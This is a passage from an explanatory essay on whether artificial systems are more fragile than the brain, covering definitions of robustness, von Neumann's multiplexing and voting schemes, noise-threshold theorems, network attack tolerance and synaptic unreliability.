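# Are artificial systems more fragile than the human brain? Noise, damage and perceptual error in brains and machines

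## What would it mean for a brain or a machine to be fragile?

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing a specified function under a specified disturbance, and a fragile system has little of it. Biologists apply the idea to cells and ecosystems, and engineers apply it to power grids and aircraft. Two claims recur in comparisons between the human brain and artificial systems. The first is that the brain shows graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance as damage or noise increases, while machines are brittle, which means they work until a disturbance passes some limit and then fail suddenly. The second is that any artificial mind complex enough to rival a human one would be fragile because of its complexity.

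*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) gives a typical version of the first claim. It argues that a nervous system of identical, highly optimised components would be "elegant but brittle", because the failure of one could make the whole system fail, whereas the brain keeps working after injury in a way that artificial systems struggle to match. John von Neumann drew a related contrast between organisms and machines in the 1940s. The claim may well hold for some machines and some kinds of damage, but nobody can test it as it stands because it doesn't specify which functions have to keep working or what disturbances they have to withstand.

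Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, make the same point with the question "Are bacteria robust?" No experiment can answer it until someone chooses a species and its surroundings, what should hold steady (movement, growth, reproduction), what to vary (temperature, pressure, nutrients) and how to score the change. In general, a claim about robustness needs a system, a function, a disturbance and a measure. "Neural networks are fragile" includes at most the system. A complete claim would be that an image classifier's accuracy at naming the object in a photograph falls by three points when an engineer deletes a random 5% of its connections.

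Findings about fragility can seem to contradict each other when they are quoted without the systems they describe. Schwarze and colleagues cite Dunne and colleagues, who found that food webs with denser connections survive the loss of species better, and Vieira and Almeida-Neto, who found the reverse for networks of species that benefit one another. Both findings can be right because they concern different systems.

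### The systems

A neuron is a cell that keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage, and when it passes a threshold, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down a thin fibre, the axon, to junctions with other cells called synapses. At a typical synapse, the spike makes the cell release molecules that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell, raising or lowering its voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

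An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic. If the input is a picture, the brightness of each dot enters the first layer as a number. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight (a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another), adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, to reduce the error. The computer stores each weight as a short string of bits, often 16 or 32, and each bit is a physical state such as the charge in a memory cell. These networks resemble the brain only loosely. *Connectionism,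 Complexity, and Living Systems* (Katyal, Parent and Alicea, 2021) describes a connection as an amalgam of axon and synapse, and the units as generic cells with no functional differences among them.

"Machine" can mean at least three things here, and arguments often confuse them. The first is a program of explicit rules, such as payroll software. A person wrote its steps, and many depend on earlier ones, so one wrong instruction can halt the program or spoil everything after it. The second is a trained network, whose weights are set by training rather than written by a person. The third is the hardware that both run on, including processors, memory, cables and a power supply. A power cut stops a network however robust its weights are, while a dead server does it no lasting harm if a copy of the weights exists elsewhere. A crash in a rule-based program therefore doesn't show that a trained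 network is unreliable.

*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) contrasts neurons, which combine storage with computation, with conventional computers, which keep memory and processor apart. When a neuron dies, the brain loses both a working part and some of what it had learned. It is therefore unclear whether the artificial equivalent of losing 1% of the brain's neurons would be losing 1% of the units, 1% of the weights, or 1% of the chips.

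### The disturbances

Three kinds of disturbance matter for the comparison, and a system can be robust to one and fragile to another.

Noise is random variation in a signal or in the parts that process it. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, respond differently to the same stimulus from trial to trial, while sensory neurons at the body's periphery are far more consistent, as Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*.

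Another kind of problem is the loss or corruption of parts. A stroke can kill neurons, an engineer can set weights in a network to zero, and a stray electrical event can flip a bit in memory. A part has a fault when it gives a wrong output or no output, whether for a moment or permanently.

Misleading input can lead a system to the wrong conclusion even when all its parts are working. A picture may be blurred or ambiguous, or someone may have tampered with it. Katyal and colleagues similarly distinguish fault tolerance from tolerance to ambiguity. *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (2021) repeats a finer division, into five kinds of robustness, for systems that combine software with physical machinery. That list treats faults and an unpredictable environment separately.

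These disturbances can also interact. Preble and colleagues added noise to the internal activity of artificial networks, shaped to match how that activity changes when an image changes, and found that it may make the networks more robust to altered images. The protection was often narrow. Noise based on one naturalistic change to the images transferred poorly to other such changes, while noise based on deliberate attacks could also help against other attacks.

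The effect of any of these disturbances depends on whether the particular instance is chosen at random or chosen to do the most harm. The impact of a disturbance p is X₀ − Xₚ, where X₀ is the system's performance when nothing is wrong and Xₚ is its performance after p. Average-case robustness concerns the mean impact of disturbances drawn at random, and worst-case robustness concerns the largest impact that any disturbance of a given size can have. The two can differ greatly. For example, a system of 1,000 parts might be able to lose any one of 999 without harm, while the last is a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole system from working. On a 100-point scale, removing one part at random lowers performance by 0.1 points on average, but removing the single point of failure lowers it by 100.

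An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, using a search to find changes that make a model get it wrong. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) tested artificial networks that predict how the brain responds to pictures. Imperceptible changes designed to alter the predictions shifted them drastically, while changes of the same size, shuffled at random, had minimal effect. Other networks, trained to resist designed changes, were much less sensitive. Both kinds predicted brain responses to ordinary pictures about equally well, so accuracy on undisturbed input did not show which networks were fragile. A fair comparison between machines and people should not set a machine's worst case against a person's average case.

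No useful system withstands everything. Ay (2020), in *Ingredients for robustness*, considers a unit with n inputs and asks when its output stays the same after some of them are removed. If the output has to survive every possible removal, it cannot depend on the inputs at all. The problem is therefore only interesting when the damage is limited to at most k of the n inputs. Any claim that a system is robust to losing parts depends on some such limit, stated or not.

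### The measure

Suppose two systems, A and B, sort pictures into two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A loses one percentage point of accuracy for each 1% of its parts that an experimenter removes, until it reaches chance. B stays at 100% accuracy until 20% of its parts are gone, then falls straight to chance.

| Parts removed | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
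| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A degrades gracefully and B is brittle, yet B is more robust at 10% loss and A is more robust at 30%. A single summary number does not settle which system is better. Schneider's R index, described by Schwarze and colleagues, averages the loss of performance as the experimenter removes parts until none remain. By that kind of average A does slightly better (a mean loss of 37.5 points against 40), but an owner who expects to lose less than a fifth of the parts over the system's lifetime should still prefer B. Accuracy at a given level of damage also leaves out one advantage of A, which is that its decline is visible early, while an observer who watches only accuracy gets no warning from B.

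Real systems produce crossing curves as well. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They counted how many photographs an attacker could get misclassified by changing each colour value by no more than a set amount. At a limit of one step on the usual 256-step scale, a network trained on deliberately altered images failed on 38% of photographs, and a second network, trained with a different protective method, failed on 43%. At four steps the first network did worse, failing on 68% against the second's 57%, and at eight steps it failed on 92% against 73%. The attacks may have missed some successful changes, so the true figures could be higher. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two non-overlapping sets of disturbance sizes, data and two classifiers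 can be constructed so that one classifier wins at every size in one set and loses at every size in the other. They checked 22 papers on the subject from three major conferences and found that 12 reported results for a single size.

The same network can also show a plateau followed by a decline in one state but not in another. *Dynamical Alignment* (2025) describes a simulated spiking network in which the experimenters deleted spikes at random, with probabilities from 0 to 80%. In one mode of operation, accuracy held steady up to a threshold and was still fairly high with 40% of spikes gone. In the other mode, the accuracy curve had a markedly different shape. A description of the system may therefore need to specify the network's mode of operation as well as the network.

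How fragile a system appears also depends on when it is tested. Withstanding a disturbance is different from recovering afterward, and many researchers call the ability to recover resilience. In one usage that Schwarze and colleagues report, a power grid is robust if blackouts are rare and resilient if they are short. Someone who checks a grid only once a day cannot tell whether it never fails or fails many times a day for a few seconds. Tests of brain injury have the same problem, because a patient's abilities a year after a stroke include both those the stroke spared and those the patient has since regained.

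### Spare parts and substitutes

Redundancy means having more parts or signals than the function needs when nothing fails. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a boat with two identical engines, which can keep going on one if the other stops. The amount of protection depends on the type of fault. If three wires carry the same yes-or-no signal, the receiver can lose any two and still read the message. If the wires can carry the wrong value, three copies protect against only one bad wire, because two bad wires would outvote the good one.

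Degeneracy means that different structures can perform the same function. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argue that it is found throughout biology, from genes to populations. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, illustrates it with two computer models of a small circuit of neurons that generates a rhythm. The models differ widely in their ion channels (the pores that carry current through a cell's membrane) and synapses, yet they fire in nearly the same pattern. But blocking one particular potassium current could disturb the rhythm in one model and leave the other unaffected. Similarly, as the temperature rises, the rhythm stays stable in some living animals and not in others.

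The difference matters most when one cause affects several parts. Contaminated fuel stops both engines of the boat at once. This is a shared error, meaning that the parts fail together and cannot correct one another. A boat with sails and oars can still move when the wind drops. This suggests a correction to the "elegant but brittle" argument. Identical parts do not by themselves make a system brittle, since a system with enough spares survives the failure of any one of them, but they do expose it to anything that disables all of them together.

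### How complex is "sufficiently complex"?

The claim that a sufficiently complex artificial mind must be fragile requires a threshold for "sufficiently complex", and researchers have not agreed on one. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, argue that no single number can capture complexity, and that how many parts are "enough" depends on the system. The number of elements matters in a fluid, the number of interactions matters in a small swarm of animals, and both matter in the brain. People who call an artificial mind complex may be referring to its number of parts (neurons, units, weights), the number and pattern of interactions among them, or the range of things the system can do. These need not increase together, since a network can gain a billion weights without gaining a new ability.

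Some definitions of complexity also bias the answer. Wiesner and Ladyman list robustness of function among the features that complex systems can exhibit, along with adaptive behaviour, modularity and memory. Treating robustness as a mark of complexity partly rules out, by definition, the claim that complexity brings fragility. If "complex" means only that a system has many interacting parts, theory and experiment can address the claim.

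## Does a more complex system have to be more fragile?

The case for yes starts with the fact that a task with more steps has more chances to fail. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step fails independently with probability p, and any failure spoils the result. The task then succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If each step fails once in a thousand times, a task of 10 steps succeeds 99% of the time, one of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts.

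In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann applied this reasoning to the early electronic computers. He estimated that a fast machine might perform 10¹² operations on a typical problem, so the probability of error per operation had to be much smaller than 10⁻¹². At exactly 10⁻¹², the machine would make one error per problem on average and would have about a 37% chance of finishing a problem without error.

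| Error rate per operation | Average errors in 10¹² operations | Chance of a faultless run |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | practically zero |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 37% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 | 99% |

Engineers of the time considered a telephone relay (an electrically operated switch) excellent if it failed once in 10⁹ operations, which puts it in the top row.

The argument holds only for steps that have to succeed. A radar set may go through billions of steps before it produces a result, but it mostly repeats the same measurement, and one bad measurement in a billion hardly alters the total. Von Neumann thought computers were exceptional because a single wrong step could ruin everything after it, but he guessed that only about 30% of their steps were critical in this way. If only those steps count, the chance of a good result at an error rate of 10⁻¹² rises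 from 37% to 74%.

### Harmless errors and conspicuous ones

Von Neumann put the number of nerve-cell firings in a human lifetime at around 10²⁰. If every firing had to go right, neurons would need an error rate far below 10⁻²⁰, and their actual rate is far higher. Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, described neurons as apparently anything but reliable, both in their individual operation and in the details of their wiring. The brain must therefore work in a way that doesn't require every step to succeed. Von Neumann also claimed that the organism itself can correct every malfunction that occurs in a normal lifetime, which is too strong, since strokes and epileptic seizures often need medical treatment.

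In his account, an organism keeps the effect of a malfunction as small as possible and repairs the damage at leisure, or permanently blocks off the faulty part. Computer engineers instead made any error as conspicuous as possible, so that they could find the faulty component and replace it at once. Their methods of diagnosis also assumed a single fault. An engineer could find it by repeatedly dividing the machine in two and checking which half contained the fault, but this stopped working once there were several faults.

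Much of the brittleness people see in machines results from this policy, which von Neumann attributed to "overcaution, generated by ignorance" rather than to a law of machines. He said engineers could design a machine to keep working through a limited number of faults, but they didn't understand their machines well enough to tell a harmless fault from the start of a general breakdown. He also blamed the materials. A damaged cell membrane usually re-forms, whereas two pieces of metal that touch by accident may weld together permanently.

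In the discussion after the lecture, the biologist Paul Weiss objected that the nervous system copes with injuries nobody could have listed in advance. Von Neumann replied that a designer has to foresee only the general kind of error. If a circuit works as long as every resistor stays within 10% of its design value, it will survive any disturbance that leaves the resistors within that range, however novel the cause. This seems right, but the designer still has to choose the range, and an unforeseen disturbance may well push a resistor outside it.

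### Counting and positional notation

Von Neumann traced part of the difference between organisms and computers to the way they represent numbers. A nerve that signals pressure fires faster as the pressure rises. It might fire 125 times a second under high pressure and 71 times a second under lower pressure. The number of pulses represents the size of the signal. Computers instead use positional notation, in which the value of a digit depends on its place.

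Counting uses about a million pulses to represent a number near a million, while decimal notation uses seven digits and binary about 20. But losing one pulse changes the number by only about a millionth, whereas misreading the first digit of 1,234,567 as a 9 adds eight million. One flipped bit in a weight can have a similar effect on an artificial network. Von Neumann saw this as an instance of a general rule that a less efficient notation is safer from error. Sending a positional number several times would also give some protection, but counting gives more.

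He found no sign of positional notation in living things, though he was unsure how much weight to give this. Grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position, are a later candidate for such a notation. Also, counting protects only against stray errors in single pulses. If the nerve ending is damaged and fires at half the proper rate, the count will be half what it should be.

### Voting when the voters are unreliable

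In the same discussion, von Neumann worked out what three computers could achieve by voting. If each makes one error in 10¹⁰ operations, any one of them would make about 100 errors on a problem of 10¹² operations and be useless. If the three compare results after every operation and continue with whatever value at least two of them share, a wrong value can get through only when two machines err on the same operation. The probability of this is 10⁻²⁰ for a given pair, and there are three pairs, so the risk over the whole problem is 10¹² × 3 × 10⁻²⁰, or about one in 33 million.

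The calculation leaves out errors by the device that compares the results. Shannon likened this to the old question of who will watch the watchman. The comparing device is also made of unreliable parts, so something must check it, and whatever does so will be made of unreliable parts too.

Von Neumann (1952) took up this problem in five lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His machines are built from simple parts, which he called organs and engineers now call gates. Each gate takes yes-or-no signals and produces one yes-or-no output by a fixed rule. He assumed that every gate, including those that take votes, gives the wrong output with the same probability ε, independently of everything else.

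Without protection, such a machine gradually loses stored information. A simple example is a memory made of one gate that keeps sending its output back to itself. If it starts out correct, the probability that it is still correct after s steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. If the gate has a 0.5% chance of error at each step (ε = 0.005), this probability falls to 68% after 100 steps and 50.3% after 500, which is close to chance.

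To counter this decay, von Neumann used the majority organ, a gate whose output matches at least two of its three inputs. Three copies of a circuit feed it the same message, and each copy is wrong with probability η. At least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Since the majority organ can itself err, the probability that its output is wrong is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeated voting feeds each round's results into the next. If the gates fail 1% of the time and the first inputs are wrong 20% of the time, successive rounds lower the error to 11%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%. If the gates fail 20% of the time, inputs that are wrong 10% of the time give outputs that are wrong 22% of the time, then 27%, then 31%, approaching 50%. The threshold between these two outcomes is a gate failure rate, ε, of 1/6, or about 17%. Below this threshold, the error settles slightly above ε.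 It can never fall below ε, because no later gate corrects the last one.

The limit of 1/6 applies only to voting. A useful machine must also compute by combining lines that carry different messages, which makes errors add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing with voting, and he proved that this construction keeps errors under control if ε is below 0.73%. However, the number of gates roughly triples with each step added to the longest chain of operations. A calculation 160 steps deep would multiply the number of gates by 3¹⁶⁰, about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

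### Bundles of lines

Von Neumann's better method, multiplexing, replaces each line in the machine with a bundle of N lines that all carry the same message. The bundle means yes if nearly all its lines are active and no if nearly none are, so a few wrong lines don't change the message. Because the answer depends on the whole bundle, the error rate of the last gate no longer limits how low the machine's error rate can be.

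Each step of the calculation then needs two stages. In the first, N gates work in parallel, each taking one line from each incoming bundle. This computes the right answer but can spread errors. If two bundles each have 4 of 5 lines active, as few as 3 of the 5 output lines may be active, which is too close to a tie to count as an answer.

The second stage, the restoring organ, pushes the bundle back towards having all its lines active or none. It splits the lines, shuffles them and sends them in threes through majority organs. If a fraction α of the incoming lines is active, about 3α² − 2α³ of the outgoing lines are. Two successive passes take a bundle from 80% active to 90% and then 97%, or from 20% to 10% and then 3%. The shuffling matters because lines split from the same source carry the same errors, and a majority organ that received three of them would pass the error on.

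For the full calculation von Neumann used a different gate, which is active unless both of its two inputs are active, and which is enough by itself to build any logical circuit. The best levels turned out to be 93% and 7%. A bundle with at least 93% of its lines active means yes, one with at most 7% means no, and anything between counts as a malfunction. The gates may fail at most 1.07% of the time. If they fail more often, the risk of malfunction stays above some fixed level however large the bundles are. Below the limit, larger bundles make malfunction as rare as anyone likes. He gave figures for gates that fail 0.5% of the time:

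| Lines in a bundle (N) | Probability of malfunction, 1952 | Recalculated by the editor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The last column comes from Michael Godfrey's 2010 edition of the lectures. A note there identifies an error in formula (27), a simplified expression for the malfunction rate, and gives values from the preceding formula instead. The correction makes little difference because, although it nearly doubles the risk at N = 10,000, about 300 extra lines would bring the risk back down.

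Von Neumann then applied the method to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds. The computer was to make no more than one error every 8 hours on average. The tubes perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, so each operation may fail with a probability of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, which requires an N of about 14,000. Raising N by a quarter, to 17,500, would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

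For a nervous system, he assumed 10¹³ basic parts, each active 10 times a second, and allowed one serious error in 10,000 years. This gives N = 28,000. If the 10¹³ parts already include the spares, far fewer separate operations need protection, and N drops to 23,000. N depends little on the allowed error rate. Allowing a serious error every six months instead of every 10,000 years only lowers it from 23,000 to 19,000.

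Each bundled operation takes three ranks of N gates, one to compute and two to restore, so the 2,500-tube computer would need about 105 million tubes. Von Neumann called this impractical with the technology of his day but not unreasonable for something with parts as small as neurons. Shannon likewise concluded that a similar scheme might explain the brain's reliability. Engineers instead built larger machines by making the parts far more reliable, and modern processors contain billions of transistors without using a bundle of 14,000 lines for every signal.

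### What the proof assumes

The 1952 result shows that a large machine made of faulty parts can be reliable, but only under certain conditions. One is that the errors are independent, which von Neumann called unrealistic because a gate's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. Suppose that a dip in the power supply upsets a whole bundle once in a million operations. The malfunction rate then cannot fall below 10⁻⁶, however many lines (N) the bundle has, and the example computer would malfunction about 14 million times in 8 hours instead of once.

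Loops cause a related difficulty. If a signal can return to the gate it came from, an error can return with it, and the machine keeps repeating the error. Von Neumann relied on the shuffling to prevent this. He suggested a particular way to shuffle the lines that he thought would work, but he did not prove it.

Multiplexing protects against noise and scattered faults, but not against design mistakes or bad input. The designer first plans the circuit as though every gate were perfect, and finally replaces each line with a bundle of N lines, so any mistake in the design is repeated in all N. A false message from outside is repeated in the same way, and a multiplexed machine would reliably process a misleading picture and reach the wrong conclusion.

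Von Neumann doubted that multiplexing describes how the brain works. He thought it followed a fixed plan too rigidly, and that the plan owed more to mathematical logic than to biology. The nervous system mixes all-or-none pulses with chemical signals that vary continuously. Its chains of operations are also short, which gives errors less opportunity to accumulate. He estimated that a signal may cross only about 10 synapses on its way from a sense organ through the brain to a muscle. He did see some similarities, such as the bundles of fibres in nerves and the pools of neurons that might serve as restoring organs, but he advised readers to take even plausible explanations of nervous activity "with a very large grain of salt".

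### McCulloch's objections

Von Neumann was unhappy with his own answer because it needed too many neurons, and better ones than real brains were likely to have, so he asked the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch to work on the problem. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch attributed these shortcomings to three of von Neumann's choices.

One was to build everything from a single logical function, which gave up a protection against error that logic provides. If A is true exactly when B is true, and someone mistakenly says only that A implies B, the statement is still true and may still support the right conclusion. A designer who can choose among many functions can arrange them so that the network gives the right output even when its parts compute slightly wrong functions. McCulloch and his collaborator Manuel Blum used this to design circuits that keep working when the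 firing thresholds of all the neurons shift together. Multiplexing is useless against a shared disturbance of this kind. McCulloch's example from nature was the control of breathing, which continues under surgical anaesthesia.

He also objected to gates with only two inputs, because real neurons have many. When neurons have more inputs, their response to most input patterns doesn't affect the final result, so errors on those patterns are harmless. Blum and Eugene Prang considered a first rank of N neurons, with N inputs each, that all feed one output neuron. With N at about 40, it didn't matter whether the first-rank neurons fired for 85% of the input patterns, even when the network had to compute the most awkward function. With N at 100, the figure was 92% for the first-rank neurons and 98% for the output neuron.

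This is why McCulloch rejected the assumption that errors appear on the output line whatever the input. A shifted threshold causes errors only for some input patterns, and a designer can try to confine them to patterns that don't matter. He granted that dying neurons often do fire regardless of their input. Even in this worst case, rich connections reduce the number of neurons needed. If each neuron errs once in 200 times and the target is one error in a million, von Neumann's scheme needs three ranks of 5,000 neurons, one to compute and two to restore the signal. Leo Verbeek showed that 10 neurons per rank are enough if each receives every line in the bundle.

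The saving is very large, but the comparison assumes that a neuron with many connections errs no more often than one with two, which may not be true of real parts. McCulloch pointed out that as such a network approaches perfect reliability, the amount of useful computation per neuron falls towards zero, much as repeating every sentence over a bad telephone line leaves less time to say anything new. Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd got around this by borrowing from the codes that engineers use to protect messages. They spread several computations over the same neurons, so that no neuron has one fixed job. This requires a denser web of connections, and in this case the added complexity makes the system reliable.

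### Limits on noise

Later mathematicians asked how much noise even the best design could tolerate. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, credits Nicholas Pippenger with the first upper limit. Pippenger considered formulas, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) adapts his argument, which starts from the fact that a gate has only a few inputs. If the answer depends on many inputs, some of them must be many gates away from the output. With three-input gates and a million inputs, at least one input has to pass through 13 gates or more. Noise weakens that input's influence at each gate, and with too much noise the output can hardly depend on it at all.

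William Evans and Leonard Schulman found a more general limit by tracking information. A gate that errs with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it. A gate with k inputs can gather information by k routes, which offsets some of the loss. For information to survive a long calculation, k(1 − 2ε)² must be greater than 1, so ε must be less than (1 − 1/√k)/2. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) notes that this limit is about 21% for three-input gates, compared with 17% for von Neumann's majority organ, so a better design may be possible in general circuits. Unger reports that Evans and Schulman also found the exact limit for formulas whose gates have an odd number of inputs. It is 1/6 for three inputs, as von Neumann found, so no better design is possible there. The limit rises to 23% for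 five inputs and 27% for seven.

Protection also takes time. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) points out that a reliable noisy formula is deeper than its noise-free equivalent because signals must also pass through the restoring gates. For circuits built on von Neumann's plan, the delay is modest because the noisy version is deeper only by a constant factor.

These theorems show that the pessimistic claim is true when the parts are noisier than the limit, because larger functions then become less reliable under any design. If the parts are quieter than the limit, a designer can make a machine of any size reliable, provided the errors are independent.

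### Robust yet fragile

A third position is that complex systems can be very robust, but that this robustness brings fragility somewhere else. The best-known evidence for it comes from networks. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási compared two kinds of simulated network. In one, most nodes had roughly the same number of links, while in the other, most had few and a small number of hubs had very many. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average number of links a signal had to cross between two remaining nodes.

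Removing 5% of the nodes at random had almost no effect on the network with hubs, because most of the nodes removed had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average path length. In the network without hubs, both kinds of removal lengthened the paths slowly and by about the same amount. The hubs therefore made the network more robust to random removal but more vulnerable to the loss of its most connected nodes.

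This experiment measured how well the nodes stayed connected, not whether the network still functioned, so it doesn't show that a power grid or a brain with hubs would fail in the same way. The result also depends on where the hubs are. Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in a map of the Internet, but John Doyle and colleagues (2005) argued that the physical Internet has no such central hubs, since its most connected routers sit near the edge of the network, where losing one affects only local users. Size alone doesn't give a network hubs either, since a square grid with a million nodes has none.

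Jean Carlson and Doyle had proposed a more general explanation, called highly optimized tolerance, in 1999. They argued that when design or evolution uses limited resources to tune a system to withstand the disturbances it usually meets, the system becomes unusually sensitive to rare disturbances and to flaws in its own protection. Their standard example was a forest where sparks start fires and a planner has to decide where to leave firebreaks.

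In a small example, a planner has 100 trees in a row and can leave three gaps, which divide the trees into four groups. A spark burns the whole group it lands in. All the sparks so far have landed among the first 12 trees, so the planner makes three groups of 4 and leaves the other 88 trees together. Each fire then destroys 4 trees, compared with 25 if the groups were equal. But if sparks start to fall evenly along the row, the tuned forest loses an average of 78 trees per fire, while the evenly divided forest still loses 25. The tuned forest is also sensitive to small flaws. If a single tree grows in the third gap, the average loss from the usual sparks rises from 4 trees to about 34.

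The tuned forest is robust yet fragile in the sense that Carlson and Doyle intended, but it doesn't show that every gain in robustness brings an equal loss elsewhere. If the planner has nine gaps instead of three, he can keep the three groups of 4 and divide the other 88 trees into seven groups of no more than 13. The usual fires are as small as before, and no fire can destroy more than 13 trees. This forest has more parts and a more elaborate layout, yet it is less fragile. The tuned forest was fragile because the planner had only three gaps and used them all to guard against one expected danger.

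### What the number of parts decides

The more operations a machine performs, the rarer malfunctions have to be, but achieving this takes surprisingly little extra redundancy. In von Neumann's figures, each tenfold cut in the malfunction rate takes a little under 1,200 extra lines per bundle. A machine that performs a million times as many operations as his example computer would therefore need bundles of about 21,000 lines instead of 14,000, an increase of about 50%.

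Whether failures build up depends on how the parts are arranged. Suppose two systems have 1,000 parts each, so they are equally complex by a simple count, and each part fails independently 1% of the time. One is a chain that needs every part to work, so it works about once in 23,000 attempts. The other needs at least 900 working parts, no matter which, so it practically always works.

Anyone who argues that an artificial mind must be fragile because it is complex has to explain why it would resemble the chain. It might, if its parts were noisier than the limits allow or if it had a single point of failure. Even the system that needs only 900 working parts would stop if a shared error disabled 101 parts.

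## How does the brain compute reliably with noisy cells?

Von Neumann's multiplexing works only if the parts fail no more than about 1% of the time, and a typical synapse fails about half the time. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, estimate that a spike arriving at a synapse in the central nervous system has a 20% to 80% chance of releasing any transmitter. Experiments in living animals suggest the chance is towards the low end of that range.

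Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, observed single synapses in slices of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They gave neurons a protein that lights up on contact with glutamate, the transmitter these cells release, then triggered one spike at a time. With 1 millimolar of calcium in the surrounding fluid, which is close to the natural level, the average synapse released glutamate after 26% of spikes, compared with 87% at 4 millimolar. At 2 millimolar, individual synapses ranged from 17% to 99%. Neighbouring synapses on the same axon failed independently, which suggests that the spike had arrived and the synapse itself had failed.

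A connection between two neurons can be more reliable than any of its synapses, because an axon often makes several synapses with the same cell. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis* models one kind of cortical connection as three to five synapses, each with a release probability of 0.3 to 0.5. Three synapses at 0.3 all fail 34% of the time, and five at 0.5 all fail only 3% of the time. *Layer Specific Development of Neocortical Pyramidal to Fast Spiking Cell Synapses* reports a median failure rate of about 5% for connections from one type of excitatory cell to one type of inhibitory cell in young rats. But *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimated release probability of about 0.1 for single synapses between certain large cortical neurons in a living animal. Five synapses of that kind would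 all fail 59% of the time.

Synapses are only one source of noise. Photons reach the eye at random times, which limits vision in dim light, and noise in motor neurons and muscle fibres makes movements vary. The channels in a neuron's membrane open and close at random, which shifts the timing of spikes. In a very thin axon, the opening of a single channel can set off a false spike. Below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, false spikes would be so frequent that the axon would be useless, and the thinnest axons in animals are about that size.

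### Averaging over many cells

The simplest remedy is to have many cells carry the same signal and to average them. Suppose there are N cells, each with noise of variance s², and the noise in any two of them has correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is

s²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N.

The 1 in the brackets comes from each cell's own noise, and (N − 1)r comes from the noise it shares with the other N − 1 cells. The table gives the variance as a multiple of s².

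| Number of cells (N) | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Averaging across enough cells can make the variance as small as needed if their noise is independent. But when each cell has variance s² and the noise in any two cells has correlation r, the variance of the average never falls below rs². At a correlation of 0.1, averaging any number of cells therefore reduces noise no more than averaging 10 independent ones.

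Researchers disagree about how large the correlations are in the cortex. Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants (2018), in the abstracts of the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, give 0.04 to 0.15 for the spike trains of nearby neurons, which would make a large population equivalent to between 7 and 25 independent cells. Lengler, Jug and Steger (2013), in *Reliable Neuronal Systems*, describe an earlier dispute over such figures. Using permanently implanted electrodes, Ecker and colleagues found negligible correlations and attributed the previous, higher values to faults in measurement and analysis. Cohen and Kohn then challenged both the new measurements and their interpretation.

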